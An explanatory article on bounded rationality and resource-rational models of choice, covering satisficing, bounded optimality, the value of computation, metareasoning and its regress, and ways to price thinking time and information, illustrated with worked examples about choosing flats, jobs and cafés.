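# Modelling people as boundedly rational: the cost of thinking and the value of thinking longer

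## Fully rational, heuristic and bounded models of choice

Bounded rationality is the study of how people decide with limited time, information and capacity to work things out. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the term in the 1950s. He wanted to replace "economic man", the figure in textbook theory who knows his options, has a settled order of preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Economists, psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on the replacement since, often by building mathematical models of how a person chooses. In one family of these models, thinking takes time and effort, and it is worth doing only while the improvement in the decision outweighs them.

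Suppose a woman is looking for a flat in a city where the good ones go within days. She has seen a few and could either see more or spend the evening comparing those. A fully rational model has her weigh everything and choose the flat with the best prospects, as though this took no time. A heuristic model has her follow a simple rule, such as taking the first flat that is good enough. A bounded model has her keep thinking until the likely improvement in her choice no longer outweighs the likely harm from delay. All three may well predict the same flat, but they describe different ways of choosing it, so they differ on what she would do if the market slowed down.

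### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the chooser's own point of view. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

A fully rational chooser takes the option *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of p(o | a)u(o) over the outcomes *o* it might lead to. Here p(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given that option, and u(o) is the outcome's utility.

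Suppose she is certain that flat A is worth 70 points to her. (All figures for her flats are fictitious.) Flat B is nicer, but the bar downstairs may be loud at night. She puts the chance of quiet at 0.6, and B would be worth 90 if quiet and 30 if loud, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66. Since this is less than 70, she takes A. The chance that somebody else signs first can be added to the sum as another outcome with its own probability and utility.

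John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would, for some assignment of utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists these conditions, which concern gambles with known probabilities. The person must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must never form a circle. If they rank P above Q and Q above R, some mixture of P and R must be exactly as good to them as Q. If they prefer P to Q, they must still prefer P when both are mixed with the same chance of R. A person can meet these conditions without doing any arithmetic. Economists who follow Milton Friedman claim only that people choose *as if* they maximised expected utility.

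### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations fully rational models require in choices of any complexity, though he granted that the unconscious mind might be better at them than the conscious one. He proposed that people simplify. A chooser can divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, using a threshold that psychologists call an aspiration level, and take the first satisfactory option she finds. Simon later named this satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". Satisficing is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information.

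Simon's own example was the sale of a house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. This treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though a rational seller would surely prefer $25,000. One of Simon's answers to this objection was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The flat hunter likewise has to take or refuse each flat before seeing the next.

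Some aspiration levels are better than others, and Simon's appendix derives the best one for the seller. On each day, the lowest price worth accepting equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and continuing optimally, so the calculation runs backward from the last day. The same method works for a flat-hunter who has three viewings left and can't return to a flat she has turned down. Each flat's utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. At the last viewing she must take what she finds, which is worth 50 on average. At the second she should accept anything above 50, which gives the last two viewings together an expected utility of 62.5. At the first she should accept only a flat above 62.5, and her average utility under this policy is 69.5. A satisficer who keeps a fixed aspiration level of 60, and takes the last flat if she has rejected the first two, averages 69.2.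 With a fixed level of 90, she averages about 59.

But to find the optimal levels, she needs to know how good the coming flats are likely to be, and she may know very little about that. Simon thought a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price until an offer met it, without calculating probabilities. More generally, he expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce.

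Looking for a good option rather than the best one can save a lot of effort. In two chess positions that Simon tried, a sequence of sixteen moves allowed roughly 10²⁴ variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 lines when he looked only for a clearly good move.

### Bounded optimality

Neither the expected-utility formula nor a fixed aspiration level includes the cost of thinking, which is whatever a person gives up by thinking longer, measured in the same units as the benefit. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, worried about this omission in 1967. He pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In a draft that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, he asked whether the theory could allow for this, and said he was inclined to believe that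 the attempt would end in paradox.

The British mathematician I. J. Good remarked in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort. In 1971 he distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The quotation comes secondhand from Russell and Subramanian's 1995 computer science paper, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

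*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a 1987 paper that went online much later, showed how a calculation might include such costs. An automated system in an intensive-care unit has to decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient with breathing trouble. The longer it computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has the condition, and the more useful the estimate becomes. Meanwhile, the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises, peaks and then falls. The system should act at the peak, even though more computing would still make the estimate more precise.

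Horvitz then adds a rougher method that improves quickly at first and slowly afterwards. While the patient is fairly stable, the slower and eventually more precise method reaches the higher peak. If the patient's oxygen becomes critically low, the discount steepens and the rough method does better. Horvitz drew these curves as qualitative sketches to illustrate the logic, without data from real patients. He used the term bounded optimality for selecting the available method with the highest net value.

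Choosing a method also takes thought. Computer scientists use the term metareasoning for deciding what to think about and when to stop. Horvitz noted that metareasoning leads to an infinite regress unless the effort spent on it is capped. Russell and Subramanian objected to type II rationality, at least on their reading of Good, because finding the best deliberation for each separate decision is often harder for a machine than making the decision itself.

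They proposed judging the whole program that produces decisions instead of each single decision. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program that could run on that machine would do better there. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long is not bounded-optimal. In their setup, each machine can run only a finite set of programs, so at least one must be bounded-optimal. A perfectly rational program may not exist, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time.

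### The resource-rational objective

Psychologists have taken over the idea, with a person in the place of the machine. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, call a sequence of mental operations resource-rational if it maximises the expected utility of its result minus the cost of the computation. For a whole thinking procedure *h*, the objective is

h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h] }

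H is the set of procedures that the person's brain can carry out, and "argmax" picks the member of H for which the expression in braces is largest. The first E averages over the results that the procedure might produce, and the second over the time and effort that it might take. Much of the cost is the opportunity cost of time, which is what the time spent on this decision would have earned in its best other use. (A related formula, the value of computation, prices a single further piece of thinking.)

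The flat hunter has now viewed six flats and wants to choose one. The table gives the net value of three procedures she could follow, each at three prices of her time.

| Procedure | Hours | Expected utility of the flat | Net, at 1 point an hour | Net, at 4 points an hour | Net, at 12 points an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go down the list and take the first acceptable flat | 0.25 | 60 | 59.75 | 59 | 57 |
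| Compare all six on rent and commute | 1 | 68 | 67 | 64 | 56 |
| Score all six on everything she noticed | 4 | 72 | 68 | 56 | 24 |

In a slow market, she should score everything. If each hour of delay loses her 4 points, she does best by considering only rent and commute, and if it loses her 12, she should satisfice. The resource-rational procedure can therefore be a heuristic, and which one it is depends on how many points she loses per hour.

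Drawing up such a table would take her longer than choosing a flat, and the model does not require her to do it. Resource-rational modellers suppose that people have mostly acquired good procedures already, through evolution, upbringing and practice, so she only has to use one. They also allow for her limited experience by requiring only that her procedure be the best one given what she could have learned about flats. That procedure may be much worse than the best one for the actual market. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is a book about this approach.

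The cost of thinking is different from the cost of getting information, an older idea in economics. In 1961 George Stigler analysed how long a buyer should keep looking for a lower price when each further shop takes time to visit. For the flat hunter, the cost of getting information includes the bus fare, the afternoon that another viewing takes, and the fee if she hires a surveyor. Once she is home with notes on six flats, she has already spent that time and money, but she may still need the evening to work out from them which flat is best. A model that included only Stigler's cost would have her choose without error as soon as she had the notes.

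### From values to choices, and back

People who face the same choice twice do not always choose the same way. A common device for handling this is the Boltzmann choice rule, in which better options are chosen more often, with one parameter for how reliably:

P(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ exp(β · V(b))

V(a) is the value of option *a*, the sum is over all available options *b* (including *a*), and β is the reliability parameter. When β is zero, every option is equally likely to be chosen. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one.

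Flats A and B are again worth 70 and 66 points. With two options, only the difference between their values matters, here 4 points. If β is 0.1, she chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%. If β is 1, the probability is 98%. A wider gap also makes her more consistent. With a gap of 8 points and a β of 0.1, she would choose A 69% of the time. The rule gives the frequency of her mistakes but not their cause, which might be haste, inattention or something the modeller left out of V.

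A modeller can also apply the rule in reverse, using Bayesian statistics to infer what a person wants from what they choose. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the modeller sees the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. To calculate it, the modeller multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

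An onlooker who does not know whether the chooser minds noise starts at even odds. Flat A is worth 70 to the chooser. Flat B is worth 66 if she minds noise and 90 if she does not, whatever happens in the bar. She takes A. With β at 0.1, the likelihood of that choice is 0.60 if she minds noise and 0.12 if she does not, so the posterior probability that she minds is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.12), about 83%. With β at 1, the same choice would leave almost no doubt that she minds. She can use the same arithmetic to judge the flats, starting from a prior about the bar and revising it after walking past late on a Friday.

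### The five steps of resource-rational analysis

Resource-rational analysis grew out of "rational analysis", which the psychologist John Anderson introduced in 1990. In Anderson's method, the modeller states the mind's goals and the structure of its environment, makes only minimal assumptions about mental limits, derives the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. Griffiths and colleagues made these limits central and described a four-step procedure. The later version has five steps because testing the model and revising it are separate steps.

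1. State the problem that the person is solving, and its ideal solution. Let the flat hunter be choosing between A and a new flat, C. Given everything she knows, A would suit her better in 70% of the ways the coming year might go. The ideal solution is to choose A, which gives her a 70% chance of ending up in the better flat.

2. Say which mental operations she has available, what each costs, and how much a closer approximation to the ideal is worth. Suppose her one operation is to imagine a way the year might go and note which flat comes out ahead. After some number of these she goes with the majority.

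3. Find the procedure with the best balance of accuracy and cost. A single imagined year gives her a 58% chance of the better flat, and three give her 61%. If each costs her the equivalent of 3 percentage points, one imagined year nets 55 and three net 52, so she should stop at one. If each costs half a point, she should go on to nine.

4. Compare the predictions with what people do. At the high cost she should choose A 70% of the time, and at the low cost about 90%. Griffiths and colleagues report an analysis of this kind by Edward Vul and others, in which a rising cost per sample moved the best procedure from maximising expected utility to "probability matching", where people choose each option about as often as it is likely to pay off.

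5. Where the predictions miss, revise the statement of the problem or the assumptions about mental operations and their costs, and derive the procedure again.

Anderson's list ended with an instruction to iterate but gave no rule for when to stop. In the five-step version, the modeller can stop once the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still depart substantially from the model. The modeller must first have made a reasonable attempt to get people's limits right from the available evidence.

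## Calculating what further thinking is worth

Someone partway through a decision can act now or do one more piece of thinking first. The value of computation is how much that thinking is expected to improve the decision, minus the cost of the thinking. Between 1988 and 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how to calculate it for game-playing programs. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea back to 1968, when James Matheson adapted it from a theory of the value of information and I. J. Good independently proposed it for chess programs.

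### The value of one computation

A man has to choose between his current job, A, which he values at exactly 10, and an offer from another firm, B. He has B's contract, pension booklet and train timetable, but he hasn't worked out how much the job is worth to him. His estimate is 9, with a standard deviation of 2, so there are about two chances in three that the true value lies between 7 and 11. He could work out B's value exactly by spending an evening with a calculator.

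If he decides now, he takes A and gets 10. If he does the sums first, he will take B whenever it comes out above 10, and A otherwise. He can therefore expect the average of whichever is larger, B or 10. In general,

VOC(c) = E[ max over a of V(a | r) ] − V(a*) − cost(c)

Here *c* is a computation (one piece of thinking) and *r* is its result. V(a | r) is the value he would give option *a* once he had that result. The option he prefers now is *a\**, and V(a\*) is the value he gives it now. As before, E averages over the possible results.

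If his uncertainty follows a normal distribution, there is a 31% chance that B comes out above 10. When it does, it beats A by 1.28 on average. The gross benefit of doing the sums is therefore 0.31 × 1.28, or about 0.40. If he values the evening at 0.25, he should do them, for a net gain of 0.15. If he values it at 0.50, he should skip them and stay where he is.

The other 69% of the time, he would do the sums and keep his job anyway. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those that take more time than the gain is worth, and those that cannot make a difference. If the sums could never bring B above 10, for example, he would choose A whatever the result. The first two terms of the formula would then cancel, leaving only the cost, so he would be slightly worse off despite knowing a good deal more about B.

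The gross benefit depends on how far apart the two estimates are and how much doing the sums could change them. In every row below, A is worth 10.

| Estimate of B | Standard deviation | Chance that B beats A | Gross benefit of the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 7 | 2 | 7% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.08 |
| 11 | 2 | 69% | 0.40 |

When his estimate of B is 7, he would change jobs only if B turned out much better than he expects, so spending the evening on the sums is worth very little. The sums are worth most when the jobs look equally good and B is still very uncertain. If the jobs look equally good but B is likely to be within 0.2 of his estimate, he could toss a coin and lose almost nothing. The sums are worth as much when B is ahead as when A is ahead by the same amount. With B at 11, he would take B now, and doing the sums would guard against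 the 31% chance that B is really worse than A.

He might also learn less from the evening than he hopes. Suppose B is back at 9 and the sums would remove only half the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The change in his estimate would then have a smaller standard deviation, about 1.4, and the gross benefit would drop from 0.40 to 0.20. That is less than the cost of 0.25, so the evening would no longer be worthwhile.

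### Looking more than one step ahead

All these figures assume that he acts as soon as he finishes the sums. Russell and Wefald made the same assumption when they valued each step of a game program's search as though it were the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, they call this assumption untenable in general, but their program for the board game Othello still soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

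*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a fuller definition, which it credits to Russell and Wefald (1991). The value of a computation is the improvement from doing it and then continuing to think optimally, minus the cost of all that thinking. The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a computation is worth doing.

Suppose job B is worth 7, plus or minus 2 for the pension and plus or minus 2 for the commute. Each is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other, so his estimate of B is 7, against 10 for A. If he works out only the pension, his estimate of B moves to 9 or 5. He keeps job A either way, so the benefit is zero, and by the one-step formula he should stop. The same is true of the commute alone. But if he works out both, there is a one in four chance that both are good, which makes B worth 11. He then gains 1 by changing jobs, so the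 gross benefit of working out both is 0.25.

He doesn't have to commit to both computations at the start. If the pension is bad, B can't be worth more than 7, so he can stop. He looks at the commute only if the pension is good, which happens half the time, so on average he does one and a half computations. Starting is worthwhile if one and a half times the cost of a computation is less than 0.25, so each computation must cost less than 1/6. If he had to do both regardless, each would have to cost less than 1/8.

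Hay and colleagues call the one-step rule myopic, and they prove that it can lead someone to stop thinking too early but never too late. It can stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. Stopping is certain to be right if the rule would also stop in every situation that further thinking could lead to. The job example doesn't meet this condition, because if the man already knew that the pension was good, the rule would favour looking at the commute at any cost below 0.5.

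### Thinking as a series of decisions

The remedy is to plan the thinking itself. Computer scientists use a Markov decision process to plan a series of actions with uncertain results. In such a model, each action leads to a new state with known probabilities, and the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A meta-level Markov decision process is one in which the actions are pieces of thinking. Its states are belief states, meaning what the person thinks about the options at a given moment. In each state they can perform a computation, which costs something and leads to a new belief state. They can also stop, take the option that now looks best and receive its expected value. The value of being in belief state *b* is then

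V(b) = max { value of the best option given b, max over c of ( E[V(b′)] − cost(c) ) }

where *b′* is the belief state after computation *c*. To solve this for the job example, start from the end and let each computation cost 0.1. If the man has found that the pension is good, looking at the commute gives him an even chance of 11 or 10, so this state is worth 10.5 − 0.1 = 10.4. If he has found that the pension is bad, he stops with 10. Before he starts, he has an even chance of reaching either state, which averages 10.2, and he must pay 0.1 to find out which. Starting is therefore worth 10.1, which beats the 10 he would get by staying put at once.

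Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. For the man with two jobs, this limit is 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 computations, and he performs 1.5 on average.

But a single deliberation may last much longer than average. In one of their examples, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with even odds. The chooser can run simulated trials of the uncertain option at a small cost each. If that cost is low enough, another trial is worth running whenever the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one, and they might stay that close for a very long time. Knowing the true rate from the start would be worth only 1/12 of a success. The total cost of an unlucky chooser's trials can exceed that, even though each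 trial was worth its cost when they ran it.

Exact solutions soon become hard to compute. Suppose a success is worth 1, each simulated trial costs 0.01, and one option has a known success rate while the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy then never runs more than 22 trials. A belief state is a count of successes and failures, so there are 276 possible belief states. With five unknown options sharing 22 trials, there would be about 65 million. Lowering the cost of a trial also makes the best policy harder to compute, because more trials become worth running. Even with one unknown option, the computation time grows with the square of 1/cost.

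The chooser also can't score each option on its own and think about the one with the highest score, because the best option to think about can depend on the value of another option, even one that is already known. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Both uncertain options have even odds, and looking up either value reduces the payoff by 0.2. If the known value is 0, it is best to start with the first option. If the known value is 1, it is better to start with the second, because the known option is now a good fallback if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25.

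Hay and colleagues suggest a "blinkered" approximation, which considers any number of further computations about one option at a time, but none about the others. This handles the pension and the commute correctly, since both concern job B. In simulations with 25 options, the blinkered rule did better than all the other rules they compared, while the myopic rule soon got stuck once no single computation could change its choice.

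The blinkered rule can still stop too early. If job A is equally likely to be worth 9 or 11 and job B is equally likely to be worth 7.5 or 9.5, learning about only one job never changes the man's choice, so the rule stops. He would switch from A to B only if he learned about both and found that A was worth 9 and B 9.5.

### Anytime algorithms

Stopping is simpler with an anytime algorithm, a procedure that can stop at any moment and still give an answer, usually a better one the longer it runs. Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. They also wanted such procedures to be easy to pause and resume.

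Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and somebody behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object before it reaches the end. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But the belt may speed up, or several objects may arrive together, so a procedure that gives no answer until it has finished would often be useless.

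Dean and Boddy describe each procedure by a performance profile, which gives the value of its answer as a function of the time spent. In the most useful case, returns diminish, meaning that each extra second adds no more value than the one before. If a robot must respond separately to several objects, each with its own deadline, it should give each small slice of time to the object whose answer would improve most. To meet the deadlines, it builds this schedule backward from the last deadline.

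With diminishing returns, looking one step ahead is enough to decide when to stop, because once the next minute isn't worthwhile, no later minute will be either. Suppose the flat hunter's three procedures were stages of a single anytime procedure. After the first quarter of an hour, she would gain about 11 points an hour until the hour was up, and 1.3 points an hour from then on. At a cost of 4 points an hour, she should stop after one hour, as before. The pension and the commute are different because the returns increase. The first computation gains nothing by itself, and the second gains something only because of the first.

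### The regress objection

Dean and Boddy did not count the time the robot spent scheduling its own deliberation. Their scheduling method was simple, and they argued that with few objects in view this time was negligible. But the man with two jobs needed a standard deviation and some knowledge of the bell curve to tell whether an evening's thought was worthwhile, and working that out is itself thinking that takes time and effort.

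Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. Choosing a sum takes thought, so the person must also choose how to think about it. That second choice takes thought too, so the person must choose how to make it, and so on without end.

*Cognitive Economics*, an economist's blog post, credits John Conlisk with emphasising this regress problem in 1996. It says that working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always harder than making the decision, and that a substantial share of applied economic theory papers might include decision costs if it weren't for the regress.

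Part of the objection is about the cost of thinking, which is limited for the man with two jobs. In the original version, with B estimated at 9, he would expect 10.40 if he could learn B's value for free. No amount of deliberation can raise his expectation above that, so all the layers of thinking together are worth at most 0.40. He also loses little by misjudging whether to think. If he skips the sums when they cost 0.25, he loses 0.15, and if he does them when they cost 0.50, he loses 0.10. He may not know these figures, but a rough sense that little is at stake would be reason enough to stop asking whether to think further.

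The rest of the objection, about consistency, is harder to answer. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asks why people would choose their decision procedures perfectly when they choose their actions imperfectly because doing better is costly. He opens by quoting Savage's question about the cost of thinking.

One of Lipman's examples is a choice between a sure $100 and a gamble that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The chooser can see the number, so a fully rational person would know at once which to take. Lipman instead treats the chooser as uncertain whether the number is prime, even though one of the two answers is logically impossible, and treats thinking as finding out which one.

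The value of a test for primes depends on what the chooser believes beforehand. If they think the number is as likely to be prime as not, the test is worth $50, because half the time it would give them $200 instead of $100. Someone else may know that only about one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, and assume this one was picked at random. For that person the test is worth only about 9 cents, so they should take the gamble straight away.

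The chooser may also be unsure how hard the test is, or whether their calculator can handle it, and they may be able to buy a book of algorithms. Lipman adds these options to the model, then the chooser's uncertainty about them, then the ways of reducing that uncertainty, and so on. He asks whether this process ever reaches a point where nothing is left to add.

Continuing through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is not enough in general, because a procedure that used a computation from every level would not belong to any of them. But Lipman proves that if the modeller continues beyond this infinite sequence, into what mathematicians call the transfinite, the model eventually contains every option that the chooser perceives, including every way of thinking further. Lipman argues that the chooser, who does not have to go through the levels as the modeller does, must then choose the option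 they think best.

Lipman's proof is non-constructive, so it doesn't show how to build the model. It also takes the chooser's perceptions as given, so it doesn't settle whether they will value the test at $50 or at 9 cents. Lipman accepts that these perceptions may be badly wrong. His result shows that it is consistent to assume people choose what they see as the best way of thinking, but it gives no reason to expect them to think for the right length of time.

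Thorstad doubts that people face anything like Lipman's final problem. He argues that the effort of solving each higher level rises quickly, while the benefit soon shrinks. He would judge each level separately. A person can face a problem about what to do, another about how to think about it and perhaps a third about how to choose a way of thinking, and each can have a best answer even if the person hasn't solved the others. He points to the view that, at the higher levels, people mostly go by feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense that an answer is right.

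Thorstad argues that a policy of accepting quick answers can be rational even when it produces an answer that is not, as in a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad cites studies in which people were slower and felt less sure on problems like this than on similar ones without a tempting wrong answer, so they seem to have sensed the risk of a mistake. People tend not to make the mistake when the numbers are different, so accepting the quick answer may be a good policy that happens to fail here.

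### Policies from learning and evolution

Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that people stop at some finite level in daily life, but that it is hard to explain why stopping there is rational. Resource-rational modellers usually answer, as they did for the flat hunter, that learning or evolution has already set the policy for when to stop thinking. People can then keep thinking when they feel torn and act when they feel sure, without calculating the value of a computation.

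This answer stops the regress, since trial and error can shape a habit without deliberation, but the habit may not be a good one. Suppose the man had to learn from experience whether an evening of sums is worth 0.25. The sums gain him 0.15 on average after subtracting that 0.25, but most of the time he keeps job A and has lost an evening. Even if he could see the result of each choice exactly, he would need about 130 decisions like this one before his average gain was two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Few people get 130 job offers, but people choose lunch or a route home thousands of times, so they have a better chance of learning how much thought those choices deserve.

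Some of what people learn from everyday choices may carry over to bigger ones. Whether the choice is between lunches or jobs, it makes sense to think longer when the options seem close and you don't know much about them. But how much longer depends on the stakes and the value of the time, and practice with lunch teaches little about either for a choice between two jobs. Natural selection has had far more trials than any one person, but it could favour only habits that worked in past conditions, which didn't include choices like comparing pension schemes.

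If people's thinking is efficient because of learning and evolution, they should stop thinking at about the right time in familiar choices with quick feedback, and do worse in rare or new ones. Experiments are needed to test this prediction.

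## Setting the cost of thinking time

To test whether people stop thinking at the right time, a modeller must first specify the cost of their thinking. The figures in the earlier examples, 0.25 for the evening of the man with two jobs and 4 points an hour for the flat hunter, were invented. For real people, the modeller has to decide how the cost is determined as well as how large it is. Every second might cost the same, or the cost might depend on what else the person could be earning or how close a deadline is. It might also depend less on time than on how hard the person thinks or how much information they take in. These choices lead to different predictions, even about whether people think longer when more money is at stake.

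### A constant price per second

The simplest assumption is that each second of thinking costs the same. This suits a client whose lawyer bills by the minute, or a short decision in a long day, where a few more seconds hardly change the value of the rest of the day.

Suppose a woman in an experiment can earn up to $10 by thinking about a problem, and the experimenter deducts a fixed sum for every second she takes. Her expected benefit after *t* seconds is B(1 − exp(−t/k)). Here B is the most that thinking could earn her, and *k* is a number of seconds that sets how slowly the benefit arrives. If *k* is 20, she can expect 63% of the $10 after 20 seconds and 86% after 40. With a price of *r* per second, her net benefit is

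N(t) = B(1 − exp(−t/k)) − rt

One more second of thinking adds benefit at a rate of (B/k)exp(−t/k), which shrinks as she goes on. She should stop when this has fallen to *r*, which happens at

t* = k ln(B / (rk))

If *r* is at least B/k, even the first second costs more than it brings in, and the best time is zero.

At 10 cents a second, she should think for 20 × ln 5, or about 32 seconds. She can then expect $8 of the $10 and pays $3.22 for the time. If the problem is worth $20, she should think for 46 seconds. Each doubling of the stakes adds about 14 seconds, so once she is thinking for longer than that, doubling the stakes less than doubles her thinking time. This happens because the benefit of thinking levels off, even though every second costs the same. A modeller who sees thinking time grow proportionally less than the stakes therefore can't conclude that each second costs more than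 the last.

Thinking time also changes fairly little with the price. Ten cents a second is $360 an hour, which is high. At $20 an hour, she should think for 90 seconds instead of 32, so cutting the price to an eighteenth less than triples the time. Greater difficulty can either lengthen or shorten the time she should spend. If the benefit arrives half as fast, with *k* at 40, she should think for 37 seconds instead of 32. But with *k* at 80 she should stop after 18 seconds, and with *k* at 100 she should not start.

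### The average reward rate

When decisions come one after another, time spent on one delays the next. The opportunity cost of a second is then what the person earns per second on average. A person who wants to earn as much as possible in a fixed period should maximise

R = V(t) / (t + g)

where V(t) is the expected reward from a decision after *t* seconds of thought, and *g* is the gap before the next decision. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, start from a formula of this kind, and they cite research on perception in which people adjusted their decision times to earn more per second.

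The best time to stop is when another second of thought would add reward at the rate R. The average reward rate R therefore replaces *r*, but the modeller calculates it instead of choosing it. Suppose the woman now faces a long series of $10 problems, with no deduction for time. If the gap between problems is 10 seconds, she should think for about 17 seconds on each, earning 21 cents a second overall. If the gap is a minute, she should think for 35 seconds and earn about 9 cents a second. She should think longer in the second case because she earns less per second overall, so each extra second of thought costs her less.

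Doubling the value of every problem wouldn't change her thinking time, because the price of her time would double too. If only one problem in a long series were worth $20, her average would barely change, and she should spend about 14 seconds more on that problem. So an experimenter might find no effect of the stakes when comparing a well-paid session with a badly paid one, but a clear effect when mixing large and small prizes in one session, even with the same people.

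This form of cost makes sense only if the person can use the time they save. A student who finishes an exam early but must stay seated until the bell gains nothing by hurrying.

### Deadlines and clocks

Someone who has until five o'clock on Friday to accept a job loses little by thinking about it on Wednesday, but will miss out on the job if they are still thinking on Saturday. The cost of thinking stays close to zero until the deadline and then jumps. The person should use most of the available time but leave a margin, and a wider one if they are unsure how long the remaining steps will take.

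With a chess clock, time becomes scarcer as the game goes on, because every minute spent now is unavailable for later moves. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) measured the actual cost of that time. A modeller can represent increasing time pressure with a smooth curve, such as a cost that grows with the square of the time. Suppose the woman in the experiment faces such a cost, set so that she still stops after 32 seconds when the problem is worth $10. For $20 she should stop after 41 seconds, an increase of 9 seconds instead of the 14 under a constant cost per second. A cost that rises faster than time therefore makes thinking times more similar across small and large decisions.

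Some deadlines are unpredictable. Another tenant could sign for a flat at any moment, so the flat hunter's expected loss from each hour of delay is the chance of losing the flat in that hour multiplied by how much better it is than her next option. This expected loss rises with the stakes, as the average reward rate does. If everything at stake in her search were worth twice as much, she should still take the same time to decide.

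### Information

Many economists put the cost on information instead of time. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumes that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line. In the resulting theory, rational inattention, all the facts may be available, but people choose which to take in. This is a cost of thinking, unlike Stigler's cost of visiting another shop. The theory suits choices such as comparing phone contracts, where all the information is on the screen but there is too much to take in.

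The usual measure is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit of information. Suppose two options are equally likely to be the better one. The mutual information between a person's choice and which option is better is one bit if the person always picks the better option, and zero if they always pick the same option.

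Sims set a hard limit on mutual information. Later models often charge a constant price per unit instead, although Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, call this a simplification and regard a cost that rises faster as reasonable too. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), worked out what a constant price implies for a choice among separate options:

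P(i | v) = P₀(i) exp(v_i / λ) / Σ P₀(j) exp(v_j / λ)

Here v_i is the true value of option *i*, and λ is the cost of one unit of information (about 1.44 bits, because the formula uses natural logarithms). P₀(i) is how often the person chooses *i*, averaged over all the situations they might face.

To choose an option more often than usual when it is good, a person needs information about when it is good. The model penalises this information by λ times the logarithm of P(i | v)/P₀(i), averaged over choices and situations. Under the best policy, an option's value minus its own penalty, λ log(P(i | v)/P₀(i)), is the same for every option the person might choose, and solving for P(i | v) gives the formula. If all the P₀ are equal, they cancel and leave the Boltzmann choice rule, with β equal to 1/λ. Otherwise, the rule favours the options the person usually chooses.

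Suppose a man has lunch at one of two cafés. The first has the better lunch on 60% of days and the second on the other 40%, always by 4 points. He can find out which is better by reading their menus online, but that takes effort. If λ is 2 points, he should go to the first café on 63% of days, and he will choose the second on 81% of the days when it is better. If λ is 5, he should go to the first on 76% of days, and he will choose the second on only 41% of the days when it is better. Under the plain Boltzmann rule with β at 1/5, he would choose it on 69% of those days. Once λ is above about 9.9, he should ignore the menus and always go to the first café. In *Resource-rational decision making*, Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021) explain some apparent mistakes in this way, such as taking a longer but simpler route to avoid the risk of getting lost.

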